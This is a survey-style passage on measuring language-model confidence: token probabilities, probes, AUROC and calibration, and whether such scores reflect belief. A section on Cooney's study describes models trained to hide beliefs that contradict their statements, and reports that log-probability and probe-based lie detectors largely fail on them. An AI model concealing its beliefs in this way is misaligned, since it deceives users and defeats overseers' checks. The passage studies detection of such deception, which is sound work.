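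They computed four measures at every token and averaged each over the response. The first two are the log probability of the top token and the entropy, with its sign reversed so that higher means more certain. The third, self-certainty, is the average negative log probability of the top 20 tokens, which is high when the lower-ranked tokens have very little probability. The fourth, the logit gap, is the difference between the logits of the top-ranked and 20th-ranked tokens.

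| Measure, averaged over the whole response | Ranking questions by accuracy | Right against wrong answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Self-certainty | 0.733 | 0.615 |
| Negative entropy | 0.664 | 0.532 |
| Log probability of the top token | 0.659 | 0.528 |

The first column shows the paper's measure of cross-question discrimination, and the second shows the within-question AUROC. Chance is 0.5 for both. Certainty ranked questions better in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, but the difference was statistically clear in only 34.

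Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. These can help in ranking questions, but they provide no pairs of right and wrong answers. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, the logit gap's score for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the comparison score of 0.615 was no longer statistically clear.

The logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but it ranked only 58.3% of pairs correctly when the right and wrong responses came from the same question. The pooled AUROC alone would not have shown this weaker result, because 99% of the right-wrong pairs across the datasets came from different questions.

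The two abilities also depend on different parts of the response. The next table uses the logit gap. The summary is the text a model writes after its reasoning, including the final answer.

| Tokens scored | Ranking questions by accuracy | Right against wrong answers to one question |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.731 | 0.626 |
| Last 1,000, without the answer | 0.733 | 0.628 |
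| Whole summary | 0.741 | 0.610 |
| Answer tokens only | – | 0.633 |

The first 1,000 tokens rank questions almost as well as the whole response does, but they don't help at all to choose between answers to the same question. Even the first 500 reach 0.691 for ranking questions. The opening apparently reflects how the model handles that kind of problem, before its attempts diverge.

The answer tokens alone were best at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the five models. In the fifth, Gemma 4 E4B, the summary did better. In every model, either the reasoning or the summary ranked questions by difficulty better than the answer tokens did. A developer who uses only the answer tokens will therefore often choose slightly better among samples but be somewhat worse at spotting hard questions.

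An AUROC of 0.633 is still low. AUROC can exceed 0.5 even when answer tokens are nearly certain after reasoning, because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 can count. The logit gap also continues to vary when the top probability is almost 1.

Removing the answer tokens from the last 1,000 tokens left the AUROC about the same, so the text around the answer must contain similar information. Within the summary, the AUROC rose from 0.537 for the first quarter to 0.621 for the last. Zhou and colleagues caution that the content changes along with the position, so the rise may not come from position alone.

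Results also varied widely between models. For GPT-OSS-20B, the within-question AUROC rose from 0.529 over the whole response to 0.584 over the last 1,000 tokens, while for Gemma 4 26B it fell from 0.568 to 0.533. A developer would need to test a given model before relying on the probabilities of its final tokens.

Zhou and colleagues used both signals to save computation. Their system samples responses to a question until 32 have high enough certainty over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has drawn 256 in total. Easy questions therefore need fewer samples. The system then takes a vote, giving more weight to responses with higher certainty over their last 500 tokens.

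This reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a simple majority vote among 256 responses, and generated 82.4% fewer tokens. The early signal accounts for the entire reduction in tokens, because weighting the votes doesn't change how many samples the system draws. A simple majority vote on the same reduced set of samples reached 78.44%, so weighting the votes by the late signal added 1.1 percentage points.

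### Where the answer first appears

If the final answer is often a copy, token probabilities might be more informative where the answer first appears in the reasoning. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) located that point in thousands of reasoning texts on mathematics, science and coding problems. They looked for the model's final answer, whether or not it was right. Searching for matching text produced many false hits, so they had another reasoning model find the first passage that derived the answer.

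They then aligned 3,200 texts at the point where the answer appeared and averaged the models' self-certainty at each position before and after it. The average spiked there in every dataset, but in a single text the spike was hard to tell from ordinary fluctuations.

The spike occurs when the answer appears, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right. The averages combine right and wrong answers, and a model may be just as certain of a wrong result it has just derived. Some of the spike may also reflect the type of token, since many of these answers are numbers, and Zhou and colleagues found that models are more certain when writing digits than words.

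The probability at this earlier point is inflated too. The first "Charleston" still follows the claim that the capital is the oldest city, so its probability depends on that claim. To learn how easily the model could have reached a different answer, one has to look at the probabilities further back, where its reasoning could have gone another way.

### Probes on reasoning text

Nagle and colleagues also trained a classifier on the final layer's hidden states to predict at each token whether the answer had already appeared. The classifier includes a whole transformer layer, so it is larger than the probes described above. When most of its last ten predictions are positive, the system stops the reasoning and prompts the model for the answer. This shortened the reasoning by 14% to 55% on average across four test sets.

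In experiments that cut the reasoning off at various points, accuracy stayed about the same once the answer had first appeared, so the later text, which often checks the result or tries another approach, rarely changed the outcome. Developers can use the classifier to detect when a model has settled on an answer, but not to predict whether that answer is right.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether the intermediate answers it reaches while reasoning are correct. The probes were highly accurate, and they could predict correctness to some extent before the model had finished writing the answer.

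Such a prediction could reflect the particular argument or only the difficulty of the problem. At the start of the reasoning, difficulty is the likelier source, since Bulut's early probe did no better than chance among attempts at the same problem. Zhou and colleagues found the same thing with token probabilities over the first 1,000 tokens. A probe placed after a fork, unlike an earlier one, could respond to the path the model has taken. To test this, researchers would have to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem at that later position.

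## Whether the reading expresses a belief in the answer

A score can predict which answers are right without being the model's own confidence. The difficulty estimate that reached an AUROC of 0.873 on DeepSeek-R1's responses did not use the text of any response, so it is not a belief of DeepSeek-R1's. Token probabilities do come from the model, but a probability of 0.9 for "Columbia" may not mean that the model is 90% sure that Columbia is the capital.

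### Three meanings of confidence

A confidence score may measure how likely the model is to write a string, how likely the answer is to be true, or how strongly the model believes the answer. Philosophers call the last of these a credence, or degree of belief. Three invented examples show how much these quantities can differ.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Chance that it is true | Degree of belief |
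|---|---|---|---|
| "John Adams", as an early US president (case A) | 0.4 | 1 | Perhaps near 1 |
| "Heads", for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, from a model that always gives its best guess | 1 | 0.6 | Perhaps 0.6 |
| A common misconception that the model has learned | 0.95 | 0 | Perhaps 0.95 |

In case A, "John Adams" and "James Monroe" are both right, and a model could be certain of both. But it writes them with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, because the probabilities of all the answers it might give must add up to 1.

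A developer who only wants to catch errors needs the probability that an answer is true, and can estimate it by recalibrating any useful score on labeled answers. Belief matters for other purposes, such as finding out whether a model is honest. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who describe a model as confident usually mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to report their internal states honestly. Good calibration isn't enough for that, because a model could achieve it just by imitating a well-calibrated speaker. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual ways of measuring these beliefs may fail even if the beliefs exist.

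### The argument from probability to belief

The step from a high token probability to a strong belief takes four premises:

1. The model gives "Columbia" a high probability as the answer to the question.
2. A model that is likely to write "Columbia" here is likely to claim that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.
3. A model that is likely to make this claim estimates that the claim is probably true.
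4. A model that estimates that a claim is probably true believes it to that degree.

If all four hold, the model strongly believes that Columbia is the capital.

The probability in the first premise depends on the user's choices. Keeling and Street point out that changing the temperature changes the probabilities, whereas a belief should depend on the model itself. They also give a good reply, which is to use the temperature from training (usually 1) and sample from the full distribution. But no prompt is a similarly natural default, and changing the prompt can change the probability much more.

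### From a string to a claim

A belief is about a claim, and many strings can express the same claim, but a token probability applies to only one string. Keeling and Street examine this problem for yes-or-no questions, where it should be easiest to solve. Suppose someone asks a model whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The first token is "Yes" with probability 0.50, another affirmative such as "Sure" with 0.20, "No" with 0.10, "probably" with 0.12, "unsure" with 0.03, and an irrelevant word such as "triangle" with 0.05. Keeling and Street consider three rules for converting such probabilities into a degree of belief, and reject all three.

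| Rule | Result here | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.50 | Other words also affirm the claim |
| Add up all the affirmative words | 0.70 | The totals for yes and no don't add up to 1 |
| Divide the affirmative total by the total for yes and no | 0.875 | "Probably" and "unsure" also express an attitude to the claim |

A more complicated rule could include "probably", but it would have to combine the strength of the word with the probability that the model writes it. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this.

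These numbers make the problem look more serious than it is in practice. If the model is told to answer "True" or "False" and does so, nearly all the probability falls on those two tokens, and the three rules give almost the same result. For open questions, grouping sampled answers by meaning handles most synonyms. Differences in the wording of the question are a harder problem. "Is Columbia the capital?" and "Is it true that Columbia is the capital?" can produce different probabilities, and there is no basis for treating one wording as the right one.

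### From a likely guess to an estimate of truth

The third premise fails if a model can be very likely to give an answer that it believes only slightly more than the alternatives. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that a model trained to answer correctly should do this. Suppose its degree of belief is 0.6 for Columbia and 0.4 for Charleston. Its expected accuracy is 60% if it always answers "Columbia", but only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) if it answers in proportion to its beliefs. Training for accuracy therefore pushes the probability of "Columbia" toward 1, even if the belief stays at 0.6.

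In one of Wagner and Abend's examples, one model states a man's date of birth plainly, and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If both aim for accuracy, both should give their best guess every time, so the probability of the date won't show which model is more confident. Wagner and Abend conclude that researchers who find token probabilities overconfident have made a category error, because these probabilities were never supposed to match the chance of being right.

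A model trained only to imitate text has no such incentive to favor its best guess. But its probabilities reflect what people write, which can differ from what is true. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

These arguments describe an ideal model. If a real model gave its best guess a probability of 1 every time, all its answers would have the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. Gabriel and Wang's first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, so real models' probabilities retain a good deal of information about which answers are right. Training may raise all the probabilities but leave those of less certain answers somewhat lower than the rest. Wagner and Abend therefore have a strong case against reading a token probability of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right, but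 a weaker one against using token probabilities to rank answers.

Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability instead, because a model whose belief in an answer is 0.6 then replies most accurately by saying 0.6. The abstract of *Position*, their version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The full paper makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator, which seems to cover probes and recalibrated scores. Wagner and Abend concede that models' stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated today. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, stated confidence also had a lower AUROC than first-token confidence in five of six comparisons.

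### From an estimate to a belief

A score can accurately estimate whether an answer is true without expressing the model's own belief. When a developer recalibrates a score or trains a probe, some of the information comes from the labels. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post by two philosophers, argues that training penalizes the probe, but not the language model, for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe's output may not match any degree of belief in the model.

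A probe may also detect something that only overlaps with truth, such as whether a statement is true and commonly believed, or true and free of negation. The philosophers trained probes on the hidden states of LLaMA 30B as it read true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. To check the effect of negation, they then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than guessing. The probes still did poorly when they were retrained with the original, positive versions of the test statements and a separate set of negations added to the training data.

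They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It trains a probe to assign probabilities to a statement and its negation that add up to 1 and are not close to each other. The probes learned to meet these conditions, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

These experiments used one older model, and a probe can fail to find a belief that exists. The philosophers leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth can help a system achieve other goals, and that only experiments can settle whether a given model tracks it. Keeling and Street similarly allow that degrees of belief might explain how a model can describe a simulated place after moving through it by text commands, but they note that learned patterns in language might explain it too.

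For information about truth to count as a belief, it should also affect what the model says and does. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, since transplanting a hidden state from one question to another changed the confidence that Gemma stated. A belief should also stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should respond to evidence. Researchers can test confidence scores for these properties without first settling what a belief is.

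### The same answer in different contexts

Kim and Kang tested most directly whether a token probability is stable. They asked five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The questions came from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects in MMLU, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. As described earlier, they then scored the same answers in different contexts, using the length-normalized likelihood.

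| User's message | Text just before the answer | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | None (the answer opens the reply) | 0.568 |
| The question alone | "Answer:" | 0.549 |
| The question and a request for only a short guess | "Answer:" | 0.721 |
| The question and a request for a guess and its probability | "Guess:" | 0.757 |

The AUROC of 0.721 is calculated from the AUROC of stated confidence, 0.702, and the gap Kim and Kang report between the two measures. The last row uses the prompt that produced the answers. The mean score rose from 0.149 in the first row to 0.732 in the last. The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, so the context changed the ranking of the answers as well as their scores.

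The instruction mattered much more than where the answer started. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply lowered the AUROC by 0.019. Adding a request for a short guess then raised it by 0.172, and the full confidence prompt added another 0.036. Kim and Kang caution that they can't attribute the change to any single part of the prompt, because they added the parts in a fixed order.

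This is probably because the bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A chat model may begin "The capital of South Carolina is", so "Columbia" has a low probability as the first word however confident the model is. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. Even the simplest multiple-choice prompt asked for only a letter, and switching to the confidence prompt changed the AUROC by just 0.043 on average.

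Some of the rise in the mean score comes from how the answers were generated. Greedy decoding picked the most probable token at each step after the confidence prompt, so the resulting answers tend to score highly there. To measure this effect, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored both sets in the same contexts. After the bare question, the two sets' average scores differed by only 0.008. After the confidence prompt, the answers generated with that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than the others. This is a large effect, but it is smaller than the overall rise of 0.583.

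The change also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in the base versions of the original five models.

### A changing belief or a poor place to measure it

These results could mean that a token probability isn't a stable belief. A request for a short answer contains no evidence about state capitals, so it shouldn't affect how strongly anyone believes that Columbia is one. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* notes that a model can treat anything in its prompt as relevant, and that the same problem affects experiments on people, who may take the wording of a question as a hint. But a request for brevity doesn't seem to hint at anything about the capital of South Carolina.

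Alternatively, the probability may express confidence only when read in the context where the model answers. We wouldn't judge a person's belief by the chance that their first word is "Columbia" unless we had asked for a one-word answer. Kim and Kang argue that no context is a neutral baseline. If a system uses the score to decide whether to give its own answer, they recommend computing it after the prompt that produced the answer. The two prompts that asked for a short guess also gave fairly similar results. Wherever the difference between token probability and stated confidence was statistically clear, the same score performed better with either prompt.

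The second interpretation explains the data better, because most of the change came from asking for a short answer. But it only supports using the token probability to predict correctness, which is a weaker claim than that the probability measures belief. The experiment does rule out treating the answer's probability as the model's belief regardless of what text comes before it. The model could still have a stable belief that affects the probability more clearly when the prompt asks for a short answer.

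### Confidence in supplied answers

Stated confidence has similar problems. Kim and Kang put answers of their choice after "Guess:" and let the models write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the dataset's main form 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed alternative. When the two forms were identical, the difference disappeared. The models' own correct answers matched the main form in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%, so the models may give more confidence to the wording they would have used.

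The models also gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the correct one got less in 22%. But obviously wrong answers, taken from unrelated questions, got an average confidence of only 0.183.

When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. The prompt didn't mention who had written the answer, so this could be a sign of sincere but false belief, and Kim and Kang suggest something similar. But the model gave the correct answer about as much confidence as its own wrong one. If it firmly believed its own answer, it should have given less confidence to an incompatible one.

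### Stability under rewording

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five confidence measures on nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using four sets of factual questions. Two measures came directly from token probabilities: the length-normalized probability of the answer, and the probability of "True" when the model judged its own answer. The others were the model's stated confidence, a rescaled version of the answer probability, and a separate classifier trained on questions and answers.

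They first varied the prompt and measured how much each score changed. For stated confidence, they used seven prompts, which asked for a number on different scales, used a different word for confidence, or offered phrases such as "Almost certain". For the other measures, they used ten versions of the instruction to answer briefly. Stated confidence varied most, and the two measures based directly on token probabilities varied less. For one answer by GPT-4o, stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, while the answer's length-normalized probability stayed between 0.80 and 1.00.

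The answer probability looks much more stable here than in Kim and Kang's experiment, probably because all ten prompts asked for a short answer. This supports the idea that the score means more when the prompt asks for one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, though, because altering the response scale is a bigger change than rephrasing "answer the question".

Xia and colleagues also compared several answers to the same question. A good measure of belief should give similar scores to answers with the same meaning and different scores to answers with different meanings. Only the answer probability and the probability of "True" responded to changes in meaning better than random scores did, but the answer probability also changed with punctuation. The rescaled probability and the classifier were more stable, but partly because they gave similar scores to nearly everything,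 and a score that never changes can't measure belief in a particular answer.

### Response to evidence

A belief should respond to relevant evidence but not to irrelevant evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) put different kinds of evidence before questions and measured the confidence of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o using stated confidence, token probability and agreement among samples. These are the results for stated confidence on SciQ, a set of science questions.

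| Evidence before the question | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 67.0% | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| Correct | 0.943 | 84.1% | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Correct, with half of it also negated | 0.945 | 84.7% | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Conflicting with the correct evidence | 0.827 | 57.2% | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| About another question | 0.714 | 53.0% | 0.861 | 70.0% |
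| Right answer from a guess or vague memory | 0.835 | 85.4% | 0.902 | 88.0% |

Correct evidence raised confidence on all three measures, as it should. Conflicting evidence had no reliable effect, except that it significantly lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence. Irrelevant evidence about another question lowered stated confidence. When the evidence gave the right answer but based it on a guess or vague memory, token probability and agreement among samples rose slightly, while stated confidence didn't change significantly.

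One weakness of the test is that the model could change its answer when the evidence changed. On GSM8K, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The higher confidence is reasonable, despite the lower accuracy, if the model switched to the answer that the false evidence supported. A fair test of belief would measure confidence in the same answer before and after the model is given the evidence.

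Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) avoid this weakness in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* by keeping the claim fixed. They gave seven models a random selection of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient had diabetes. Each model had to reply "T" or "F", and they took the probabilities of these tokens as its confidence. They then showed it the remaining measurements and asked again.

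Bayes' theorem determines how far the second probability should move. If a is the probability of the new measurements for a patient with diabetes and b is their probability for one without, then

P(after) = a × P(before) / (a × P(before) + b × (1 − P(before)))

For example, if P(before) is 0.3, a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, the new probability should be 0.56. Pal and colleagues obtained a and b from the same model. The mean squared gap between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B (a typical gap of about 0.24) and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models (typical gaps of about 0.33 to 0.50).

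The models may have estimated a and b badly, which would produce a gap even if they updated sensibly. But another result doesn't depend on those estimates. For every model except GPT-4o, the token probability after all the measurements predicted the diagnosis worse than the token probability after only the first selection.

### Agreement with action

If a person says that an event is 70% likely but bets against it at even odds, we doubt that the 70% was sincere. Pal and colleagues checked language models for this kind of inconsistency, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured each model's confidence both from its probabilities for "T" and "F" and from the probability it stated. Then they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. The model should have bet on the event if its confidence was higher than the market's, and against it if its confidence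 was lower.

Each model bet in the direction its confidence implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet in the opposite direction more often than not. Difficulty with betting in general probably doesn't explain this, because most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. Each model's bets were also fairly consistent when Pal and colleagues changed the goal it should maximize. The directions of its bets under different goals had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90.

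The market price complicates the result, because the models saw it only after giving their own probability and may have revised that probability before betting. A sensible forecaster with a confidence of 0.7 who sees a market price of 0.6 might conclude that the price reflects better information and lower their estimate. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the market as fair, although it also included instructions to bet in line with one's beliefs. A better test would measure confidence again after showing the price.

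In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A model should keep its more confident answers more often than its less confident ones. They scored this from −1 (the model keeps its least confident answers most often) to 1 (it always keeps more confident answers at least as often as less confident ones). They measured confidence by token probabilities or by agreement among samples, and averaged the scores over four datasets.

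| Model | Score with token probability | Score with agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.585 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.761 | 0.573 |
| Mistral Small | 0.421 | 0.684 |

With token probabilities, GPT-4o scored 0.836 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.436. These averages are positive, so the readings have some connection with behavior. But the choice of measure can reverse the result. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama scored −0.891 with token probabilities and 0.636 with agreement among samples. The two measures can't both be accurate readings of the same belief. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency they found may come from poor confidence measures rather than from the models.

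### Models with known beliefs

All these tests compare confidence readings with behavior, because nobody knows independently what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to remove this uncertainty by using 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. He verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to new tasks. He then tested four lie detectors: a classifier based on log probabilities, two kinds of probe, and a judge that read the written reasoning.

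In tests of 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had told the model to lie. On the models with hidden beliefs, the log-probability classifier and both probes did much worse. Only the judge still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest statements. Part of the judge's advantage came from how Cooney had verified the beliefs, which favored beliefs that a reader could find in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

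If token probabilities measured belief itself, they should still have done so when these models were lying. They might reflect belief better in ordinary short answers than they did here, because a model answering a trivia question usually has no reason to hide what it believes.

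## Comparing confidence readings across models

A developer with two models may want to know which one's mistakes are easier to catch, or may send each question to both and keep the more confident answer. Both uses require comparable scores, but a score of 0.8 often means different things in different models because they split answers into different tokens, use different chat formats and have sharper or flatter distributions after training. The models also get different questions wrong, so their AUROCs are usually computed on different sets of right and wrong answers.

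### One token in one model, three in another

Suppose models X and Y, when asked for the capital of South Carolina, both answer "Columbia" with probability 0.5, "Charleston" with probability 0.3 and "Columbus" with probability 0.2. Model X has a single token for each name. Model Y splits "Columbia" into "Col", "umb" and "ia", splits "Columbus" into "Col", "umb" and "us", and starts "Charleston" with "Char". Y therefore gives "Col" a probability of 0.7, then "umb" a probability of 1, and then "ia" a probability of about 0.71 (0.5 / 0.7).

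| Score for "Columbia" | Model X (one token) | Model Y (three tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Entropy at the first token | 1.49 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Gabriel and Wang's φ | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy over whole answers | 1.49 bits | 1.49 bits |
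| Expected agreement among samples | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Y looks more confident on the first five scores, although both models would write "Columbia" half the time. The change of vocabulary doesn't affect the last three scores because they describe whole answers.

Length normalization, which is meant to make long and short answers comparable, counts length in tokens, so the result depends on each model's vocabulary. Counting characters instead avoids this. If two models each give "Columbia" a probability of 0.5, taking the eighth root for its eight letters gives 0.92 for both, even if they split the word into different numbers of tokens.

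Tokenization can also change the AUROC. Suppose a right answer has a sequence probability of 0.5 and a wrong answer to another question has 0.3. If each answer is one token, the right answer has the higher length-normalized likelihood. If a second model assigns the same sequence probabilities but splits the wrong answer into four tokens, the wrong answer's score rises to 0.74, above the right answer's 0.5.

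The choice of formula also matters in real data. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) compared five ways of scoring multi-token answers: the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean, the lowest probability, the sequence probability and the first token alone. For each model, the ECE of the best and worst formulas differed by 0.15 to 0.29. These are one developer's own tests and have not been peer reviewed.

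Sequence probability isn't fully comparable across models either, because one model may divide its probability among more wordings of the same answer than another model does. Grouping answers by meaning corrects for this.

### Spaces, templates and sharpness

In most vocabularies, a word with a space before it and the same word without one are different tokens. A model normally continues "Answer:" with a space and then the name. A script that looks up "Columbia" without the space may therefore find a probability near zero, even if the model is almost certain to name the city. Some vocabularies can also make the space a separate token, as with Llama 2's opening space, and a script that doesn't account for this would treat the space as the first answer token.

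Each family of chat models also has its own template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Two models from different families therefore never read exactly the same text in normal use. When Kim and Kang moved "Answer:" from one side of these markers to the other, the answer also gained or lost its leading space. The ECE gap between token probability and stated confidence changed by only 0.031 on average, but they scored the correct version of the token, with or without the space, each time.

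The instruction matters more, but its effect varies by model. Switching from a bare question to the full confidence prompt clearly changed the comparison of AUROCs in 17 of 20 settings for the instruction-tuned models, but in only 12 of 20 for their base versions. A prompt can therefore favor one model just because that model had more training in following instructions.

Post-training can also sharpen the distribution, much as lowering the temperature does. Suppose every question has two options, and one model's logits are exactly twice another's. When the first model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the second gives it only 0.75. A cutoff of 0.9 would then be much easier for the first model's answers to pass. The two models would still have equal AUROCs, because doubling the logits doesn't change how two-option answers rank by confidence.

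With more options, sharpening can also change how answers rank by confidence. For example, an answer with a probability of 0.50 and one alternative at 0.50 ranks above an answer with 0.45 and eleven alternatives at 0.05 each. Doubling the logits leaves the first at 0.50 and raises the second to 0.88.

A change that raises every score will improve the ECE of an accurate model and worsen the ECE of an inaccurate one. Kim and Kang's data show this pattern. Token scores were higher with the prompt that produced the answers than with the bare question. That prompt also gave a better ECE in eight of the ten settings where accuracy was above 50%, but in none of those where accuracy was below 50%. A developer who compares two models by ECE in a single context may therefore be measuring mostly their accuracy.

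In Sneiderman's tests, ECE on the same multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.066 for Qwen3-235B to 0.564 for the small model Gemma-3n-E4B. Calibration also varied with the type of question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B had an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 39%. Most of its answers had a confidence above 90%, and only 41% of those were right.

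### An audit with two definitions of first-token confidence

Researchers sometimes use "first-token confidence" for two different numbers. The raw version is the probability of the predicted answer letter. The normalized version divides this by the total probability of all the valid letters. In the earlier example, where "Sure" leaves only 0.03 for the letters, if C has 0.02 of that, its raw confidence is 0.02 and its normalized confidence is 0.67.

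Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much this choice matters. Their main comparison covers five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five datasets cover film review sentiment, entailment between sentences, news topics, school science (ARC-Challenge) and a harder version of MMLU with ten options (MMLU-Pro). Each model answered the same 500 examples from each dataset with five different prompts, giving 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Each letter from A to J is a single token in all five vocabularies, so differences in tokenization don't affect the letters themselves.

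They computed the ECE with both definitions in every combination. The table shows the absolute difference between the two.

| Prompt | Mean difference in ECE | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction before the question | 0.135 | 0.596 |
| Reordered instruction | 0.085 | 0.502 |
| Three solved examples | 0.247 | 0.655 |
| Different output format, or step-by-step reasoning | 0.173 | 0.825 |
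| No explicit instruction | 0.107 | 0.501 |
| All prompts | 0.149 | 0.825 |

The largest difference was for Mistral on film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalized ones. The median difference was only 0.065, so in many cases the choice of definition has little effect.

Karmakar and Chatterjee don't report whether the order of the models changes between the two definitions, but it easily could. On MMLU-Pro, the normalized ECEs were 0.085 for Llama, 0.125 for Mistral, 0.192 for Phi, 0.315 for Qwen and 0.497 for Gemma. Three of the four gaps between neighbors are smaller than the average difference between the definitions, which is 0.149. They also don't report AUROC, which could change because the total probability of the letters varies from question to question.

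They recommend the normalized version because it is easier to compare across papers and across tasks with different numbers of options. The total probability of the option letters is worth reporting too, because normalizing hides a low total.

The audit does show that the ranking of models changes with the rule for finding the answer, though it ranks them by accuracy rather than confidence. On ARC-Challenge, one prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but under the default rule the first character of the reply was taken as the answer. Most replies began with a word such as "The" or "Let", so they were marked wrong. Karmakar and Chatterjee then tried two fixes on the same replies. In one, they searched the text for phrases such as "Final answer". In the other, they appended "Final answer:" and made the model choose a letter.

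| Model | Average accuracy with other prompts | First character | Text search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

Qwen ranks last in accuracy with the text search but first with the forced letter, because it sometimes repeated letters until it reached the length limit, which caused errors in the search. Gemma ranks first when the rule reads only the first character, although it is the least accurate model with the other prompts. AUROC and ECE both depend on which answers are marked correct, so errors in extracting the answers would distort them too.

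### Why a higher AUROC can mislead

An AUROC compares the confidence scores of a model's right answers with those of its own wrong answers. Two models that answer the same questions get different ones wrong, and one may get far more wrong. In this invented example, models V and W answer the same 100 questions, and each gives a high score to 50 of its answers and a low score to the other 50.

| | Model V | Model W |
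|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a high score | 48 | 45 |
| Right answers with a low score | 42 | 5 |
| Wrong answers with a high score | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong answers with a low score | 8 | 45 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Error rate over all answers | 10% | 50% |
| Error rate over the 50 high-scoring answers | 4% | 10% |

V is the better model to rely on, even though W has a much higher AUROC. If both withhold their low-scoring answers, V makes two errors and W makes five. Even if V answers everything, its error rate is no higher than W's after W has withheld half its answers.

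A model's AUROC can also fall because the model has improved. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly with a score of 0.9, gets 40 obscure questions wrong with a score of 0.2, and repeats 10 common misconceptions with a score of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.9. A new version learns the 40 obscure facts and answers those questions with a score of 0.9 too. The AUROC falls to 0.5 because the only remaining errors, the misconceptions, have the same score as the right answers. Yet the new version makes 10 errors instead of 50, and it gives those 10 the same score as before.

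On PopQA, Gabriel and Wang found the highest first-token AUROC in Qwen, which also had the lowest accuracy. The low accuracy may have raised the AUROC, which is a reason not to call Qwen's confidence the most useful. AUROC is safer for comparing two scores from the same model on the same answers, as Gabriel and Wang mainly did.
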